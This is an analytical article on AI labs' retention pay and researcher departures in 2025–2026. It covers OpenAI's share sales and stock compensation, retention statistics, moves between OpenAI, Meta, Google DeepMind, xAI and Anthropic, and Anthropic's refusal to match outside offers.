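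However, an employee who has just sold $30 million of stock no longer needs her salary. She can found a company, take a year off or join a lab that pays less but does work she prefers. Less of her wealth also depends on OpenAI's success.

How a share sale affects retention probably depends on how long an employee has been at the lab. A researcher in her first year cannot sell, but she sees that others can, which gives her more reason to stay. For a veteran with little unvested stock, the sale mostly makes it easier to leave. If this is right, a lab that runs a large sale should give its veterans new grants at about the same time. Comparing resignations before and after each sale would test this, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

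Employees sold only about two-thirds of the stock OpenAI had authorised for the October 2025 sale. A person briefed on internal discussions told CNBC that the company saw this as a vote of confidence in its long-term prospects. Bloomberg's source said only that it could be one. Both sources were anonymous, and OpenAI stood to benefit from that interpretation.

Take-up looks low only against the enlarged limit, since the $6.6 billion sold was more than the $6 billion originally planned. The $30 million cap may have stopped the 75 or so people who reached it from selling more. Some holders had probably sold to SoftBank within the previous year, and others may have spread their sales over several years for tax reasons.

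A researcher can be confident in the stock without wanting to stay at the company. If she expects a higher price next year, she has reason to keep her vested shares even if she plans to resign next month. Based on the $730 billion valuation, a share sold in August 2026 fetched up to 46 per cent more than one sold in October 2025.

### What the stock costs

OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based compensation in 2025, according to the *Journal* figures that Nusca cites. Fortune reported an average of $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. Zitron later reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that leaked audited accounts put the year's revenue at $13.07 billion, and Garfinkle (2026) repeated the figure in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*. The expected stock compensation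 equals about 46 per cent of that revenue, down from more than 100 per cent in 2024.

Probably few OpenAI employees earned the average. If 200 top researchers each accounted for $10 million of the expense, in line with reported pay at the top, their share would be a third of the total, and the other 3,800 employees would average about $1.05 million. Among those 3,800, engineers presumably got much more than office staff. The average also leaves out salaries.

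The $6 billion figure is still a forecast. Zitron's published summary of the accounts has no separate line for stock-based compensation, but it allows a rough check. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. That left about $8.6 billion for researchers' salaries and stock and for other suppliers. A $6 billion stock expense, with part of it charged to other departments, would fit within that amount but take up much of it. OpenAI's June 2026 listing documents were confidential, so they did not give the public a better figure.

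The best evidence for xAI is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which covers xAI and X together as SpaceX's AI segment. In 2025 the segment's employee costs rose by $775 million in research and development (a figure that includes some overheads), $519 million in sales and administration, and $90 million in the cost of running its services. These increases combine salaries, benefits and stock, so they do not show how much xAI spent on equity to keep its researchers. Depreciation on the segment's AI chips alone added $1.67 billion to its research spending that year, more than the three increases combined.

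## Who left, who stayed and who returned

Retention pay works if fewer people leave than would have left without it. Nobody can observe how many would have left, and no lab has published the nearest substitute, a comparison of similar researchers who did and did not get retention pay.

News reports mostly name individuals. A list of famous departures omits everyone who stayed and the lesser-known engineers who left.

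Retention rates and ratios of arrivals to departures are more informative. A retention rate is the share of people hired in some period who are still at the company after a fixed time. A ratio of arrivals to departures is the number of people who join for each one who leaves, so it depends on hiring as much as on leaving. A lab that loses 80 researchers in a year has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 960, but only 2 to 1 if it hires 160.

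The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated two-year retention rates from LinkedIn profiles. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports ratios that the data company Zeki Data calculated for researchers and advanced engineers. The yearly loss in the table is calculated from SignalFire's rates, assuming that people leave at a steady pace.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied yearly loss | Arrivals per departure (Zeki Data) |
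|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire published its retention rates in May 2025, before Meta's recruiting drive, so they are a baseline and don't reflect anything the labs did that summer. They cover all kinds of staff, and Meta's rate covers the whole company. SignalFire measured people hired at least two years earlier, although Fortune (2025) described them as hired over the previous two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives their hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023.

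Retention rates and hiring ratios can rank a company very differently. Meta has the lowest retention rate in the table, yet Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) called it "Best in Show" because it had gained two engineers for each one it lost. The ratios also vary by source. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reported two to three hires per departure at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, far below Zeki's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI. SignalFire counted engineers of every kind, which may explain much of the gap.

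### OpenAI's losses to Meta

By 28 June 2025, eight OpenAI researchers were known to be going to Meta. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai came from the Zurich office, and Trapit Bansal had worked on reasoning models. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) named the other four as Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June added Huiwen Chang and Ji Lin, bringing the total to at least ten.

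The ten people Meta recruited from OpenAI equalled about 1 per cent of the roughly 1,000 technical staff who later qualified for OpenAI's August award. At the 18 per cent annual departure rate implied by SignalFire's figure, about 15 of those staff would leave in an ordinary month, so Meta's recruiting did not add an extraordinary number of departures. The losses hurt OpenAI because several of the ten had, according to Zuckerberg's memo, worked on GPT-4o and the company's reasoning models.

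Refusals are harder to count. Meta had picked out 50 to 100 elite researchers across the industry, according to a report in The Register cited in *Google abandons $200M Scale AI partnership after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Buntz, 2025). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the most specific account of refusals. He said on a podcast in late 2025 that Meta had gone after half of his direct reports and that all of them had turned it down, according to *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025). Chen also said that Zuckerberg had delivered home-made soup to researchers he wanted, and that Chen himself had begun taking soup to people he hoped to hire from Meta.

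Chen attributed the refusals to conviction. He said he had not heard anyone, even people with offers from Meta, say that Meta would be first to build artificial general intelligence. He may be right, but his direct reports are a poor sample because they are senior, so OpenAI had most reason to improve their pay. He may also have counted only the people who reported to him at the time of the podcast, which would leave out anyone who had already accepted Meta's offer.

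All ten of the named departures came before OpenAI announced its award on 6 August, but departures to Meta would likely have slowed in the autumn of 2025 even without it. Meta froze hiring in its AI division in August, and the researchers most eager to leave had probably already gone.

People left OpenAI in 2026 while the award was still paying out. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* lists several, including the executive Brad Lightcap, who left in August after eight years to start his own venture, and a researcher who left in July to found a drug-discovery company. That company raised $2 billion before it had a name, so the few remaining instalments of a bonus worth single-digit millions would hardly have persuaded its founder to stay at OpenAI.

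### Researchers who came back

On 27 August 2025, The Decoder (2025) cited a *Wired* report that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Knight was the engineer who had moved from Tesla to xAI the year before. Shengjia Zhao, one of Meta's most prominent recruits, reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI too.

These cases suggest that the largest offer doesn't always decide where a researcher works. But they don't show that OpenAI's retention pay worked, because it had failed to keep the researchers who later returned. None of the three men's terms are public, so Verma and Knight may have returned for more money than they had earned before.

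A larger group returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz rejoined in January 2026 (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). By May, the lab had lost 13 of its 42 founding members and three of its six co-founders, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*.

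Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave. In late July she announced that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically", and that she wanted more predictable work with a narrower scope. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining, reportedly to work on using AI models to build better ones. The Next Web doubts that this job is calmer, though it may be calmer than running a start-up, since she no longer has to raise money or retain staff. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) cites her move as a reason for investors to demand stricter terms for keeping founders.

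New equity or OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to drop its vesting cliff could have drawn the Thinking Machines group back. The company's one-time award cannot have been a reason, because reportedly only people employed there in July 2025 qualified.

By dropping the vesting cliff, OpenAI also let returning researchers keep part of their new grants if they left again within a year. Metz went to Meta in August 2026, seven months after his return. Under the old twelve-month cliff, a researcher who resigned after seven months would have kept none of her new grant. Without the cliff, if the grant vests evenly over four years, she keeps 7/48 of it, or about $1.5 million of a $10 million grant. Nobody has reported what Metz earned at OpenAI, what he gave up or what Meta paid him.

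### Google DeepMind's reversal

Hassabis had some reason to play down Meta's spending in July 2025. DeepMind's two-year retention was almost as high as Anthropic's, and its losses to Meta looked modest, although they included Jack Rae, a principal researcher who left to lead the first stage of training for Meta's models. Zuckerberg also pursued DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Buntz wrote that Google responded by promoting Kavukcuoglu to senior vice-president, reporting directly to its chief executive. He stayed, and in August 2026 he took over running DeepMind when Hassabis stepped back to become its chairman. Google could not offer many people a promotion like that, even if it may cost little money.

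Zeki Data found that DeepMind gained about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Slower hiring could produce that drop without any rise in resignations. Weaker recruiting does seem to be part of the explanation, since DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26.

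Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. DeepMind probably ended the year with more specialists in language and multimodal models than it started with, although Zeki also reported a net loss of them. These specialists made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and only 15.6 per cent of joiners, but two people joined for every one who left, so DeepMind would have gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies and may have missed some.

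Google DeepMind has lost some of its leading researchers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within a day of his departure, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper. Of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have now left DeepMind. In August the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years at Google to found a start-up with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

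In 2024, Google spent more than $2 billion to license technology from Shazeer's company, Character.AI, and rehire him and part of his team, according to eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026). Other reports put the deal at $2.7 billion. Shazeer left again less than two years later, though the money was not purely a retention payment, since it also paid for the technology and the other team members.

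Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of owning stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. A former engineer said that people who came before 2023 had joined a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also tightened its publishing rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers.

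### xAI's founders

Musk said in August 2025 that strong engineers were leaving Meta for xAI, without giving names or a number. Keeping senior people proved harder. By 11 February 2026 six of xAI's twelve founders had left, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported:

| Founder | Left | What is known of the reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | mid-2024 | joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | no reason reported |
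| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Lyme disease; became an adviser |
| Tony Wu | February 2026 | no reason reported |
| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | thanked Musk publicly; no reason reported |

At least six other researchers left within a few weeks of Wu and Ba. Another founder, Guodong Zhang, who ran image generation, announced his departure on 12 March. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) also reported that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, had left. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) later reported a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complaining that most of the founders had left between February and late March. Four of the twelve founders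 had already gone by the end of January, so if "most" means at least seven, hardly any remained by April.

The timing suggests that a payout influenced Wu and Ba's decisions to leave. They left between 2 February, when SpaceX took over xAI, and 27 February, the deadline for staff to choose cash for their vested shares. For the first time, founders could be sure how much they would be paid for those shares and when, and staying longer would have earned them only the stock that was still vesting. But the payout cannot explain the four earlier exits, and it gave nobody a positive reason to resign, since people who stayed could take the same cash.

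Reorganisation fits the March departures better. On the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. He may not have wanted to keep the people who built it, and some of the founders may have been pushed out. Dissatisfaction probably also contributed. Nolan cites reported tensions over the pace of work and Musk's frustration with the weak response to xAI's chatbot "companions", while governments were investigating sexual images that its Grok chatbot had made without people's consent.

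Most likely, conflict and reorganisation gave people reasons to leave, and the merger meant they could afford to. This is only a guess, because hardly any of the founders have explained why they left. If it is right, more unvested stock might have delayed some exits by a few months, but it would not have kept anyone Musk wanted to replace.

### Why researchers move

Money clearly drew some researchers to Meta, which attracted a fifth of DeepMind's leavers. But more of them went to Anthropic, and Verma and Knight left Meta within weeks, which suggests that current pay was not the main factor. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers also worry that AI will automate much of their own work and weaken their bargaining power. Someone who expects that to happen within three years has reason to prefer cash now to stock that vests in the fourth year, which makes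 long grants less effective.

Expected stock gains explain more of the pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing fast and still private, while DeepMind paid in shares of Alphabet, which was already so large that its stock could not plausibly rise tenfold in a few years. This could explain why researchers left DeepMind for both rivals. But OpenAI's stock was also rising quickly, so expected gains don't explain SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way.

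A shortage of computing power may explain why people left Thinking Machines, a start-up with billions of dollars but far fewer chips than its rivals. A company-wide shortage cannot explain DeepMind's losses, because Google has as much computing power as almost anyone. But a researcher might still leave if Google gave the chips to Gemini instead of her project, so her own share may matter more than the company's total.

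Mission and trust in leaders are hard to separate as motives. Former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Both motives also lead people to leave the labs that benefit from them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026 and joined a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

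### Anthropic, which refused to match

Anthropic is the most useful comparison because it faced the same recruiters and responded differently. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on the Big Technology Podcast in the summer of 2025 that he would not match Meta's offers to individuals. He argued this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop. Chen had raised the same worry at OpenAI in June, but OpenAI kept talking privately to people who had offers.

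Anthropic seems to have lost little by refusing. In his memo, Zuckerberg named one recruit from Anthropic, Joel Pobar, and seven from OpenAI, though OpenAI had more people to lose. SignalFire measured the 80 per cent retention rate before Meta's drive, so it is not evidence for the policy. Zeki's ratio of 22 to 1 for 2025 is better evidence because it covers the months when Meta was recruiting.

That ratio could simply reflect fast hiring, but there is a rough way to check. If a lab's headcount grows by a fraction g in a year and r people join for each one who leaves, the leavers make up

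g / (r − 1)

of the staff it had at the start. Zeki put yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at about 152 per cent for Anthropic and 97 per cent for OpenAI. With the 2025 ratios, this gives departures of about 7 per cent a year at Anthropic and 21 per cent at OpenAI. The growth rates are averages over several years, so neither result is precise, but a threefold difference is too large to put down to hiring alone.

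OpenAI might not have done as well as Anthropic if it had refused to match outside offers. Investors were quickly driving up the value of Anthropic's stock, which gave its staff a financial reason to stay without a counteroffer. This was partly why Amodei could turn down a bidding war. When the company listed on 19 November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, though early staff must hold far more than recent recruits.

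The listing will test how much of Anthropic's retention depended on that stock. Directors, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the later dates, which also apply to other shareholders: another 303 million shares become saleable on 15 December, about a billion more by 2 February 2027, and 1.7 billion shortly after the company reports its annual results. Like OpenAI's share sales, these dates do not in themselves reward anyone for staying. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures, but it is too early to know whether they will happen.

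Some employees left Anthropic before its stock market listing. Cat Wu, who ran the product side of its coding tool, Claude Code, had joined OpenAI by 5 November, and TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported three important departures from the Claude Code team in two weeks. Amodei has reportedly worried more about new recruits than about departures, and a source told Axios that he was concerned about people joining for the money. Fore (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun testing candidates' attitudes to money and mission in interviews. Recruits who joined mainly for the stock are also the most likely to leave if its price falls.
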